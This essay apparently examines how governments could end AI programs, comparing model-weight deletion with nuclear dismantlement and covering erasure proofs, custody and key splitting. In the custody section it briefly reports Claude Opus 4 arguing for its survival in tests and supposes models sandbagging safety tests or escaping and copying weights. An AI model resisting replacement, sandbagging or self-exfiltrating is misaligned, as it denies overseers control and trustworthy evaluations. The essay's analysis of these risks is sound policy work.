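*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by IPFM, an independent group of experts, counts 49.4 tonnes of US plutonium as not directly available for weapons at the start of 2025. Most of it was still in weapon components, and only 3 tonnes were under international safeguards. At roughly 4 kilograms per warhead, the 49.4 tonnes would be enough for about 12,000 warheads, about as many as the country has dismantled since 1994.

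"Surplus" is a policy label that a later government can remove. IPFM reports that France has said it will use material from weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones if it needs them. The United States was able to change its plans each time because the plutonium was still in storage. A government that locks up a model's weights "for now" would leave its successors the same freedom. It would also feel less pressure to decide what to do with the weights, because storing a few disks costs far less than guarding plutonium.

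### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide, pieced together what happened from official documents, program records and interviews with senior staff. Its account is in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

When the South African government decided to stop production in November 1989, it had six complete devices and the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. The devices were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. On 26 February 1990 President F.W. de Klerk gave a written order to dismantle them all, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had made it.

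A steering committee drew up the procedures, and de Klerk approved them that July. Staff at Armscor, the state arms company that held the weapons, sorted the other parts by how much they revealed about the design. They cut up and melted the sensitive ones, detonated the explosive ones and kept some of the rest as raw material. In July 1991, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The last uranium went back on 6 September, and the country's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September. By then Armscor had decontaminated its weapons workshops.

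When the first inspectors arrived in November 1991, South Africa had not told them about its nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the inventory South Africa submitted that year did not mention its weapons program. De Klerk announced the program to parliament only on 24 March 1993. He had ordered its documents destroyed a week earlier, and officials finished the day before his speech. South African History Online gives an estimate of 12,000 documents destroyed. The destruction was later explained as a way to keep any successor government from rebuilding the weapons, but it also left historians with large gaps in the record.

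Armscor's dismantling records were short handwritten lists, and it had none for the first device, which was built for a demonstration test. To work around these gaps, the inspectors matched serial numbers on leftover parts against surviving log books from the weapons' construction. They then advised South Africa to finish the destruction, and to destroy the remaining records after allowing three months for further questions.

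They defined an item as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if restoring it would be slower or more expensive than starting again. The agency applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. Workers filled them with sand and reinforced concrete plugs until reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

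#### Rebuilding the production history

Inspectors had to verify that the state's declaration of its uranium was correct and complete. They can check correctness, meaning that the declared items are as declared, by weighing and sampling them. Completeness, meaning that the state has declared everything it should have, is much harder to verify because inspectors must rule out a hidden stock.

The IAEA tackled completeness by reconstructing some 15 years of production, a process it first described in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The method relies on the fact that an enrichment plant moves uranium-235 around but does not create or destroy it:

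uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If South Africa had hidden some of the enriched uranium it produced, its declared output would be less than the uranium fed into the plant. When inspectors compared the two amounts for the pilot plant, which had made the weapons uranium, they didn't match.

A hidden stock was one possible reason, and poor bookkeeping was another. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but the depleted waste loosely, because they thought the waste was worth little. Small errors in measuring the waste can greatly affect the uranium-235 balance. Suppose a plant uses about 109 tonnes of natural uranium to make 500 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, leaving waste that contains 0.3% uranium-235. The waste will hold about 326 kilograms of uranium-235, so a 10% error in measuring it will put the balance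 off by about 33 kilograms, around two-thirds of the uranium-235 in one South African weapon.

The inspectors therefore turned to thousands of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given which sections were running and when it had shut down. They also had data on its electricity consumption from 1980 onwards and technical reports on the chemical losses peculiar to its process. In 1993 the IAEA reported that this estimate was consistent with the declared amount, and that further work on the records had greatly reduced the mismatch in the uranium-235 balance. The agency had also traced the weapons uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to Armscor and back.

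This worked partly by luck. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. A country that may one day have to prove that its AI program has ended should keep the program's computing and electricity logs, even while it deletes the model.

Site visits revealed less. In 1992, acting on a tip, inspectors went to the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari. They saw a metal building with a concrete floor, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed never tested a device there, but the range contained its two test shafts. The inspectors did not report the shafts until after de Klerk's announcement. Three officials who took part in the IAEA's work, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, later wrote that the announcement complicated a mission that already needed a great deal of staff time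 and South African help.

*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) describes years of work after the 1993 finding to measure small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums. These measurements slightly raised the declared total. The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010.

#### The uranium that stayed

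South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium. Albright estimates that the country had produced about 990 kilograms, including 385 kilograms in the seven weapon cores. It later used some to fuel a research reactor and to make medical isotopes. At the end of 2014 it still had an estimated 220 to 250 kilograms of unused uranium enriched to 80% or 90%, enough for about four weapons of the old design.

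The United States has tried to persuade South Africa to send its highly enriched uranium abroad. In a reply to a parliamentary question, published on the People's Assembly website, the South African government confirmed that it has neither diluted the material nor sent it to the United States. The IAEA monitors the material remotely around the clock and makes unannounced visits. The energy minister again confirmed the stockpile in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024), but the enrichment level is classified. The weapons program has ended by any reasonable standard, although some of its specialists later supplied other countries' programs. A future government that expelled the inspectors would still have the weapons material that takes longest to make.

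### Ukraine

Ukraine never had its own program to build nuclear warheads, but when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, there were more of them on its territory than Britain, France and China had combined. About 1,900 were strategic warheads, meant for long-range missiles and bombers, and more than 2,000 were smaller tactical ones.

Moscow kept the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine. In 1992 Ukraine took administrative command of the troops who guarded and serviced the missiles. It could probably have obstructed a launch, but it could not order one. Specialists still disagree about how long it would have needed to gain full control. Ukraine had capable rocket engineers and a factory that had built some of the missiles, but it had no plant for making or refurbishing warheads. The warheads it held were ageing and depended on Russian servicing.

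Ukraine sent the tactical warheads to Russia first. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the shipments because Ukraine had no way to know whether Russia was destroying the weapons or keeping them. The shipments resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantlement, and the last tactical warheads left that May.

The strategic warheads took longer because Ukraine wanted something in return. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would supply Ukrainian power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and that the United States would advance Russia $60 million to get this started. Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads within ten months. Russia also agreed to write off some Ukrainian energy debts in return for the tactical warheads, and US aid helped pay for destroying missiles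 and silos.

The political part of the bargain was the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. US negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The memorandum created no means of enforcement. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996.

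Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and many Ukrainians now think the transfer was a mistake. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Bill Clinton, who negotiated the deal as US president, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about his part in it and that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

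Steven Pifer, one of the US negotiators, argues that keeping the warheads would have isolated Ukraine and lost it Western support while its economy was collapsing. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine had working control of the weapons. Pifer seems right about the 1990s, since Ukraine would have had to survive several dangerous years before it had a usable deterrent, but it might still have been able to bargain for more. Ukraine received most of the compensation it was promised, but the security assurances depended on the later goodwill of Russia, the country it feared most. A state that gives up an AI program in return for promises would face the same problem, because the program would be hard to rebuild if the promises were broken.

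### Fissile material and model weights

The nuclear cases were manageable largely because the material was scarce. South Africa took almost twelve years, including a two-year stoppage, to make its 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Model weights stop being scarce once somebody copies them, and someone with access to a one-terabyte file of weights could do that in about 13 minutes over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second, leaving the original in place.

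The audit that worked best in South Africa can't be used to count copies of a model's weights. Computing logs could support a similar audit of training, because a large run uses a great deal of chip time and electricity, and an unexplained gap in the logs might reveal an undeclared model. But copying uses almost no computing or power, so a program with a hundred copies of its weights would have nearly the same records as a program with one.

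Nuclear accounts are imperfect as well. The US government's plutonium balance for 1944 to 2009 has a discrepancy of 2.4 tonnes, mostly put down to measurement and record-keeping errors. That would be enough for 600 weapons at 4 kilograms each. The number is uncomfortably large, but it gives other states some idea of how large a hidden arsenal could be. There is no similar way to estimate how many hidden copies of a model could exist.

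Model weights are more like South Africa's design documents than its uranium. Inspectors could establish that officials had destroyed papers, but could not prove that nobody had kept a photocopy. That doubt was tolerable because the designs were no use without the uranium, which the IAEA could count. The closest AI equivalent of the uranium is chips, which are also scarce and countable, but running a copy of the weights takes only a few of them.

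The IAEA's definition of destruction is also much stricter when applied to model weights. A melted weapon part meets it whatever happens to the other parts. Erasing one copy of a model achieves very little if another survives, because restoring the model from that copy is far faster and cheaper than training it again. Transfers like Ukraine's raise the same difficulty, since each warhead that reached Russia had left Ukraine, but a state that sends its weights abroad may still have copies at home.

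Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a pit, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a 2006 expert study cited by Nuclear Watch New Mexico found that pits last at least a century. Making more plutonium is still slow and expensive, so locking it away can hold a country back for a long time. However, Barnett's estimates of falling training costs suggest that deleting an AI model would delay a determined rival, or a later government, by less each year.

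Unlike nuclear weapons, model weights leave no radioactive waste, so a government disposing of them doesn't need to spend thirty years and billions of dollars choosing a disposal site. Overwriting a disk usually takes less than a day, but officials must first find every disk that holds a copy.

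## Deleting trained weights and proving the deletion

A government that decides to delete a model has to erase every device it knows holds the weights. To convince states that distrust it, it also has to prove that those devices are empty and that no other copy exists. Engineers can erase a device with standard tools, and they have begun testing a way to prove the erasure on AI hardware. Nobody has found a way to prove that no other copy exists.

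### Where the copies are

During training, each group of chips in a cluster holds a full copy of the weights and works on a different part of the data. These copies are in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Checkpoints last longer because the training software saves them to disk. A run that saves one every hour for three months writes about 2,160 of them, and each can be several times larger than the finished model because it also includes the data needed to resume training. When the software automatically deletes old checkpoints, it only marks their space as free. The weights stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

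More copies appear once people start using the model. Every cluster that serves users needs at least one, and backup systems copy whatever is on the disks they cover. A cloud provider may keep the same file in several buildings in case one burns down. Contractors and outside testers may have their own copies, each only about a terabyte.

Altered copies are the hardest to find. Officials can search their storage for exact copies by comparing hashes, short strings calculated from each file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the search would miss a version that a hospital had trained further on its own records, or one that an engineer had compressed to a quarter of the size to run on fewer chips. Either version would keep most of the original's abilities.

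### Erasing a known device

The current US guidance on sanitisation, which means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable, is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. It gives advice on destroying encryption keys, but for other techniques it refers agencies to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency (NSA) specifications or to a standard of their own. The July 2025 draft explains in more detail how each method can fail. NIST's guidelines don't automatically apply to national security systems, so the classified part of an AI program would probably follow the NSA's rules.

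The simplest method is to overwrite every location that ordinary software can reach. This works well on a healthy magnetic disk. Some organisations used to repeat the overwrite up to 39 times, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

Overwriting is much less reliable on the flash drives that AI clusters use for fast storage. Flash cells wear out, so the drive spreads writes across them and keeps spare cells that ordinary software can't address. In the draft's example, a drive has 900 gigabytes of usable space but physically holds 1,024, and old data may be anywhere in the larger space. Most modern drives have a built-in sanitise command that can reach the spare cells, but the operator has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

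Key destruction is the fastest method. If a drive has encrypted everything since it was new, erasing the encryption key makes the contents unreadable in a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. The method fails if somebody stored weights on the drive before turning encryption on. It also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, because the encrypted weights are still on the drive and anyone who finds the key can read them. A typical key is only 32 bytes long. For weights in a commercial cloud, key destruction may be the only option, because the customer has no access to the physical drives. A program that uses cloud storage should therefore control its own keys from the first day.

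Physical destruction requires the least trust in the drive, but it has to be thorough. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a laboratory may be able to read parts of a drive that has been bent or shot through. They would also limit shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot. For a dangerous model, that leaves melting, burning or dissolving the drive. Powerful magnets, once a common way to wipe disks, can't reliably erase flash memory. Phonecheck, which sells erasure software, says in its guide *What NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changes for Device Sanitization* that the final guidance doesn't approve magnets for destroying drives.

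Broken drives are easy to overlook. Drives fail regularly in large clusters, and operators often return them to the manufacturer under warranty. Nobody can overwrite a failed drive, but a laboratory might still read part of a checkpoint from it. The inventory should therefore include drives that left the building before the cancellation, and a program with sensitive weights would do better to pay for replacements and keep the broken drives.

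For a dangerous model, it makes sense to use several methods in turn. Staff can destroy the encryption keys immediately, so that the drives are unreadable in the meantime, then run the sanitise commands and send the drives to a furnace. NIST recommends that somebody sign a certificate for each device, stating the method and how they checked the result. These certificates are good evidence for a government's own auditors, but foreign inspectors have little reason to believe them.

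### Proving that a device is empty

Foreign inspectors can't confirm that the weights are gone just by reading a server's disks, because the server's own software handles the request and an operator could have altered it to show empty space where there is data. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by making the server fill its storage with random data that the inspectors have prescribed. The server can't compress random data, so if 15 terabytes of storage contain 15 terabytes of the prescribed data, there is no room for a model.

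*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) develops tests of this kind for small internet-connected devices that might carry malware. The device first fills its memory with prescribed data. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one at a time, and accepts the proof only if each answer is correct and arrives within a time limit. Without the time limit, a cheater could keep the weights in place of some of the prescribed data, then recalculate the missing data or fetch it from another machine when the inspector asked for it.

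If a cheater leaves a fraction f of the storage unfilled and the inspector makes n random challenges, the chance of catching the cheater is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Hiding a 1-terabyte model on a 15-terabyte store leaves about 6.7% of the store unfilled. One challenge would probably miss the gap, but 100 would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.067)^100, or about 99.9%. Smaller files take more challenges to detect, as these calculations for the same store show.

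| Hidden data | Share of the store | 100 challenges | 1,000 challenges | 10,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 6.7% | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Model compressed to 250 GB | 1.7% | 81% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Small model or adapter, 10 GB | 0.07% | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |

Extra challenges take little time. If each takes a millisecond, 10,000 take ten seconds, though the inspector also needs time to work out the correct answers. Splitting the model across many machines doesn't help the cheater, provided the inspector makes as many challenges to each one. With a terabyte spread over 1,000 stores of this size and 100 challenges to each store, the chance of detection is still about 99.9%.

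The formula assumes that the cheater leaves some locations unfilled, but a cheater might instead store part of the information about every location. Bursuc and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any strategy, even if the cheater has unlimited computing power. When the inspector sends all the random data and memory is divided into 32-byte blocks, their result still gives at least a 99.8% chance of catching the hidden terabyte.

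On flash drives, the proof covers only the storage that software can address, which leaves out the spare cells. If a 15-terabyte store had the same proportion of spare cells as the drive in NIST's example, about 2 terabytes would go untested, enough for two copies of the model. An ordinary user couldn't deliberately put files there, but a state that could modify the drives' internal software might. Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish their test from a forensic erasure tool, which is meant to remove every trace that a laboratory might recover. An inspector who suspects a well-equipped state would still want to see the drives destroyed.

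### Amodo's measurements

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports the results of the engineering company Amodo's tests of the method on AI hardware. The team began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all the space on an attached flash drive. The team then took measurements on server hardware with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs.

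Amodo first had to decide where the random data should come from. Sending it over a fast network link would take two to three hours for the 500 terabytes in a full rack of servers. The team instead used a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the inspector sends a short random seed and the server generates the data itself. The server calculates a label for each memory location with a hash function, H:

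label = H(location number, labels of the parent locations)

A location's parents are other locations in a fixed network, and they have parents of their own. The server can't calculate a label without first calculating everything that label depends on. The inspector needs to work out only the labels it plans to ask for, and doesn't have to store the whole set.

Some labels, such as those near the start of the network, are easy to recalculate. A cheater could delete them to make room for weights and recalculate them on demand. The server therefore keeps only labels that would take a long time to recalculate and discards the others after using them. Filling memory this way is slow. If Amodo had treated 130 gigabytes of memory as one network, the server would have had to calculate more than 2,000 labels for every one it kept, which would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into chunks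 with smaller networks, and filling many chunks in parallel, reduces the time to minutes.

Small networks also make cheating easier, so Amodo has to keep the networks above a minimum size. The condition is q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can calculate within the time limit and γ (gamma) is the smallest number needed to recreate a missing label. At 40.9 million hashes a second and a time limit of one millisecond, q is 40,900 for the server's main memory. Amodo set γ at 65,536, the next power of two, and used 32,768 for the GPUs' memory, which has a different hash function.

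This margin is thin, because a cheater with a secret processor twice as fast could calculate 81,800 hashes in time. Widening it would take relatively little extra time, because the work for each label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of γ. Doubling γ would add only about 13% to the filling time. Allowing for a processor 100 times as fast would nearly double it, though the calculation would also need more working memory, which the test can't wipe. An inspector could therefore allow for the other side having much better hardware than it admits.

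Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, a four-GPU server in an Nvidia rack, would take 43 minutes. It scaled this figure up from its measurements and hasn't yet timed a wipe on a real GB200. It has also corrected its results once, because the first version left out part of the security requirement.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's 1-terabyte test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160. Filling it took about 95 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

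Amodo wants wipes that take minutes because it has regular checks on working data centres in mind. A wipe that takes a day is much less of a problem when a program is closing for good. If the government doesn't need the drives, inspectors can watch workers remove and burn them, then have the machines switched off to empty the working memory. The proof of secure erasure is more useful when the hardware is going to a new owner with its drives still inside.

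A full cluster is also harder to test than one tray. Amodo points out that every device has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move the weights from an untested disk to one that has already passed. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that means filling about 25,000 trays together, along with the network switches, which also have memory. Amodo expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped on each system. That is far too little to hold a large model, but across 25,000 trays it could add up to 25 terabytes. The erasing software would take up much of this space, and inspectors would have to check that software in some other way.

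The device might also get help from another machine during the test. Earlier versions of the proof required the inspector to isolate the device completely, for example in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues show that this is unnecessary if any helper is too far away to answer in time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so with Amodo's time limit a helper could in theory be 100 kilometres away. The inspector could set a much shorter limit, since data-centre networks respond in microseconds, but a machine in the next rack might still be fast enough. The inspector would therefore probably have to cut the cluster off from everything outside it during the test.

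### Copies that nobody declared

A proof of secure erasure can't show whether copies of the weights remain on a drive that the inspectors have never seen. NIST's draft doesn't help find such drives, because it assumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is.

Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He points out that surveillance starting after training can't detect a copy made earlier. Tamper-proof logs from the whole training run might not be enough, because the developer has physical access to the hardware and could much more easily than an outsider extract the weights without leaving a record. He therefore thinks that developing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, and that governments should prevent such a model from being trained.

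He is right that nobody can offer certainty, but states accept arms control agreements without it, and a program can do a lot to reduce the chance that a copy of the weights survives. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people could have copied the weights, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy exists would be about 18%. With 20 such people, it would be about 2%. This calculation wouldn't apply to a copy made on government orders. Even so, a program that limited access from the beginning would have a much stronger case that no copies remain than one that let every engineer download the model.

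The most promising partial remedy is to start keeping records before training begins, in a form that outsiders can check. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival governments might do this. The developer would give an independent body a hash of every checkpoint, which would establish what existed at each point without revealing the weights. Simple devices on the network cables would also hash the traffic entering and leaving the monitored machines. Inspectors could later pick some of these traffic hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching traffic in a sealed facility on the developer's site. Each side's computers would then rerun the declared work to see whether it explained the traffic.

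Random checks can detect a large file leaving a data centre. If a terabyte of weights left as a million one-megabyte pieces, and inspectors checked only one piece of traffic in every 100,000, they would have a better than 99.99% chance of picking at least one piece of the model. They would still have to recognise it as something the declared work couldn't explain. Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat in secret has to escape notice every time, so the checks only need to make the risk of exposure outweigh the likely gain.

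The system would answer part of Barnett's objection, since it would monitor the network from the start and give inspectors a complete list of declared checkpoints to ask about. It wouldn't prevent somebody from carrying a drive out of the building. Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and sensors for that, and assumes that workers installed all the monitoring equipment correctly. The design is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find faults, and no state has tried it on a frontier training run.

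Records of this kind can't be created afterwards. If monitoring began in the third month of a four-month run, the developer could account for the later checkpoints but not for a copy of an earlier one, which might need only a few more weeks of training. No frontier developer is known to have kept records that would satisfy a rival state, so anyone deleting one of today's models would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as inspections and staff interviews. It may be more realistic for other states to assume that a copy survives and concentrate on the chips that could run it.

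### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics appears to offer a way to prove deletion. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a scheme for encrypting a message so that the recipient can later prove they have deleted it. The sender encodes the message in some quantum particles using one setting, and random check values in others using a second setting. Nobody can measure a particle accurately in both settings. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the check setting and returns the results. If the check values are correct, the sender knows that the recipient has destroyed too much information to read the message, even if they later get the key.

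Certified deletion works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Model weights are ordinary, or classical, data, which anyone can copy perfectly. Computers train and run today's models in classical form, so encoding one copy in quantum particles would do nothing about the others. In principle, a foreign custodian could use certified deletion to prove that it had given up an encrypted copy without ever decrypting it. But the country that trained the model already had the weights in classical form, and measuring a later copy can't show what the country did with them.

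### The Tinner files and Project Coast

Governments have tried to destroy dangerous information before, and copies have survived even in their own archives. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized files from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. They suspected the family of working for Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani nuclear engineer whose smuggling network supplied Libya's weapons program. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) reports that the family's computers held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data, including designs for a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

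*Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation (GPDel), records that the cabinet decided on 14 November 2007 to destroy everything that investigators had seized. The stated reason was to keep the designs out of the wrong hands. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that the IAEA oversaw the destruction at the government's request. Conditions were about as favourable as officials could hope for, because the order was clear, experts witnessed the destruction and the government held all the known files.

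In December 2008, federal prosecutors reported that copies of some of the files were still in their archive. GPDel traced them to a May 2006 police report that filled 39 binders, including attached copies of seized documents. The police had made the copies for ordinary investigative work a year and a half before the cabinet's decision, and the officials who carried out the destruction missed them. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the copies included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The government let prosecutors use a version with filler text in place of the sensitive passages, and later destroyed the copies.

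Even a perfect search of Swiss archives would not have found copies held abroad. Albright quotes a senior IAEA official who doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the designs, and Crail relays a report that investigators had also found the warhead design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Destroying the files also destroyed evidence in a criminal case. A diplomat told Crail that a country able to protect so many bank accounts could surely guard a few CDs, and suspected that the government really wanted to hide the family's work with Western intelligence agencies. Other states might be just as suspicious if a government deleted a model before anyone had examined it.

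South Africa had a similar experience with Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons program. The military doctor Wouter Basson ran it from the early 1980s. As the program closed in 1993, officials had its technical records copied onto optical disks for safekeeping and expected Basson to destroy the paper files. In January 1997, police arrested him in Pretoria on suspicion of selling ecstasy. They later found trunks full of Project Coast documents that he had left with an associate.

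A drugs investigation uncovered the documents about four years after they were supposed to have been destroyed. They became important evidence for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which held public hearings on the program in 1998. Nobody can be sure that they were the last remaining copies. Model weights would be easier to hide than trunks of paper, because one trunk could hold several hundred portable drives, each large enough for a frontier model.

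## Keeping the weights in custody or transferring them

A government that deletes a model can't reverse the decision later, and it can't prove that no other copy exists. It may therefore prefer to keep one copy in custody or give the weights to someone else. Guards and a secure building would cost far more than disk space. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of AI systems, cites estimates from three chatbots, each of which put the cost of storing one copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year.

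### Reasons for and against keeping a model

If a program ended in an accident or a scandal, the weights are evidence. Investigators who have the model can run tests that the original testers didn't think of. For example, a commission that suspects a benefits model of treating one region unfairly could run old applications through it again with only the addresses changed. Researchers may also later develop tools to detect whether an old model deliberately underperformed on its safety tests, but they could use them on the model only if its weights had been kept.

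Officials can rarely rule out an undeclared copy of the weights, so deleting the official copy might leave a thief with the only one. Keeping the official copy would let defenders work out what the stolen model can do and prepare for it, but this only helps if somebody does the work. For instance, defenders could have their copy search for software flaws, then fix them before the thief can exploit them.

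A stored copy also lets a government restart its program without paying for a new training run. Other states may therefore treat the cancellation as a pause.

The main argument against keeping the weights is that someone could steal them and run the model without restrictions. The US research institute RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief may be able to infer the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. A later government might also be tempted to bring the model back in an emergency, whatever the reason for shutting it down. The remaining danger is loss of control. A file on an unplugged drive can't do anything, but a model that researchers load for study might try to escape, and AI agents elsewhere on a network might copy weights they can reach.

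### Anthropic's promise and Häggström's objection

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses, but doesn't promise to act on them.

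Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason. It also hopes to make models less likely to resist retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, and it misbehaved when the testers left it no ethical way to object.

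Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays after it asked for somewhere to share its musings. The company hasn't promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Since Opus 3 still runs, it needs the same protection as a model that hasn't been retired.

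The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for promising to preserve its models' weights. But his *On model weight preservation* asks what should happen if the company discovers, some time after release, that a model is extremely good at building biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out of the company's systems. He finds this situation plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise. He also rejects keeping weights to stop models from misbehaving, arguing that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they shouldn't have built it.

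One of Häggström's readers replied that researchers could study the dangerous model in an offline, high-security facility and delete it on a fixed date. *Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more believable than an absolute one.

The essay also casts doubt on whether preservation would benefit the model. Storing your DNA wouldn't help you survive death, even if somebody later used it to create a person with the same genes. Weights hold much more of a model's psychology than DNA holds of a person's, but the author doubts that this is enough for survival. A model that reasoned the same way wouldn't be reassured by a promise to preserve its weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz thinks the promise is worthwhile anyway, because future models will know how people treated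 earlier ones and will respond accordingly.

Häggström's objection is a good reason for governments not to promise to keep every model. The welfare argument may justify storing a harmless model, because storage costs so little, but it is too speculative to justify keeping one that could help kill thousands of people. Research and defence are better reasons to keep a dangerous model, but only while someone has such work to do on it.

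### How custody could work

No government is known to have published a custody procedure for a frontier model, but a government could build one from existing techniques. Officials would encrypt one copy of the weights, along with the software needed to run the model, on a machine that has never been connected to a network. They would store the encrypted copy in two guarded buildings, in case one burned down, and delete every other copy they could find. Magnetic tape would be a better choice than flash drives, which can lose data after a few years without power, but officials would still have to check the tapes regularly and replace them as they aged.

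The encryption key needs the most careful handling, because anyone with the key and a tape has the model. If one official holds the key, that official can open the archive alone. Cutting the key into three pieces is a poor solution, because losing any piece makes the archive unreadable, and each piece reveals part of the key.

#### Dividing the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each holder receives a different point on the line.

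Suppose the secret is 9. The program's officials pick a random slope, say 5, and work modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17:

f(x) = 9 + 5x (mod 17)

- Parliament receives f(1) = 14.
- The supreme court receives f(2) = 19, which becomes 2.
- A nuclear inspectorate receives f(3) = 24, which becomes 7.

Any two of parliament, the court and the inspectorate can recover the secret. Parliament and the court subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 14 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from parliament's share gives the secret, 14 − 5 = 9. The court and the inspectorate get the same slope, 7 − 2 = 5, and subtracting it twice from the court's share gives 2 − 10 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17. Parliament and the inspectorate are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between their shares, 7 − 14 = −7, or 10 modulo 17. The slope is again 5, and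 the secret is 14 − 5 = 9.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Parliament's 14 fits a secret of 9 with a slope of 5 and a secret of 3 with a slope of 11 equally well. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help parliament guess. A real key would need a prime number far larger than 17. To require three shares instead of two, the officials would use a curve with an x² term, and each additional share required would add one more power of x.

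Requiring more shares to reconstruct the key makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share during the storage period, a thief has a 10% chance of getting each share, and all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
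| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

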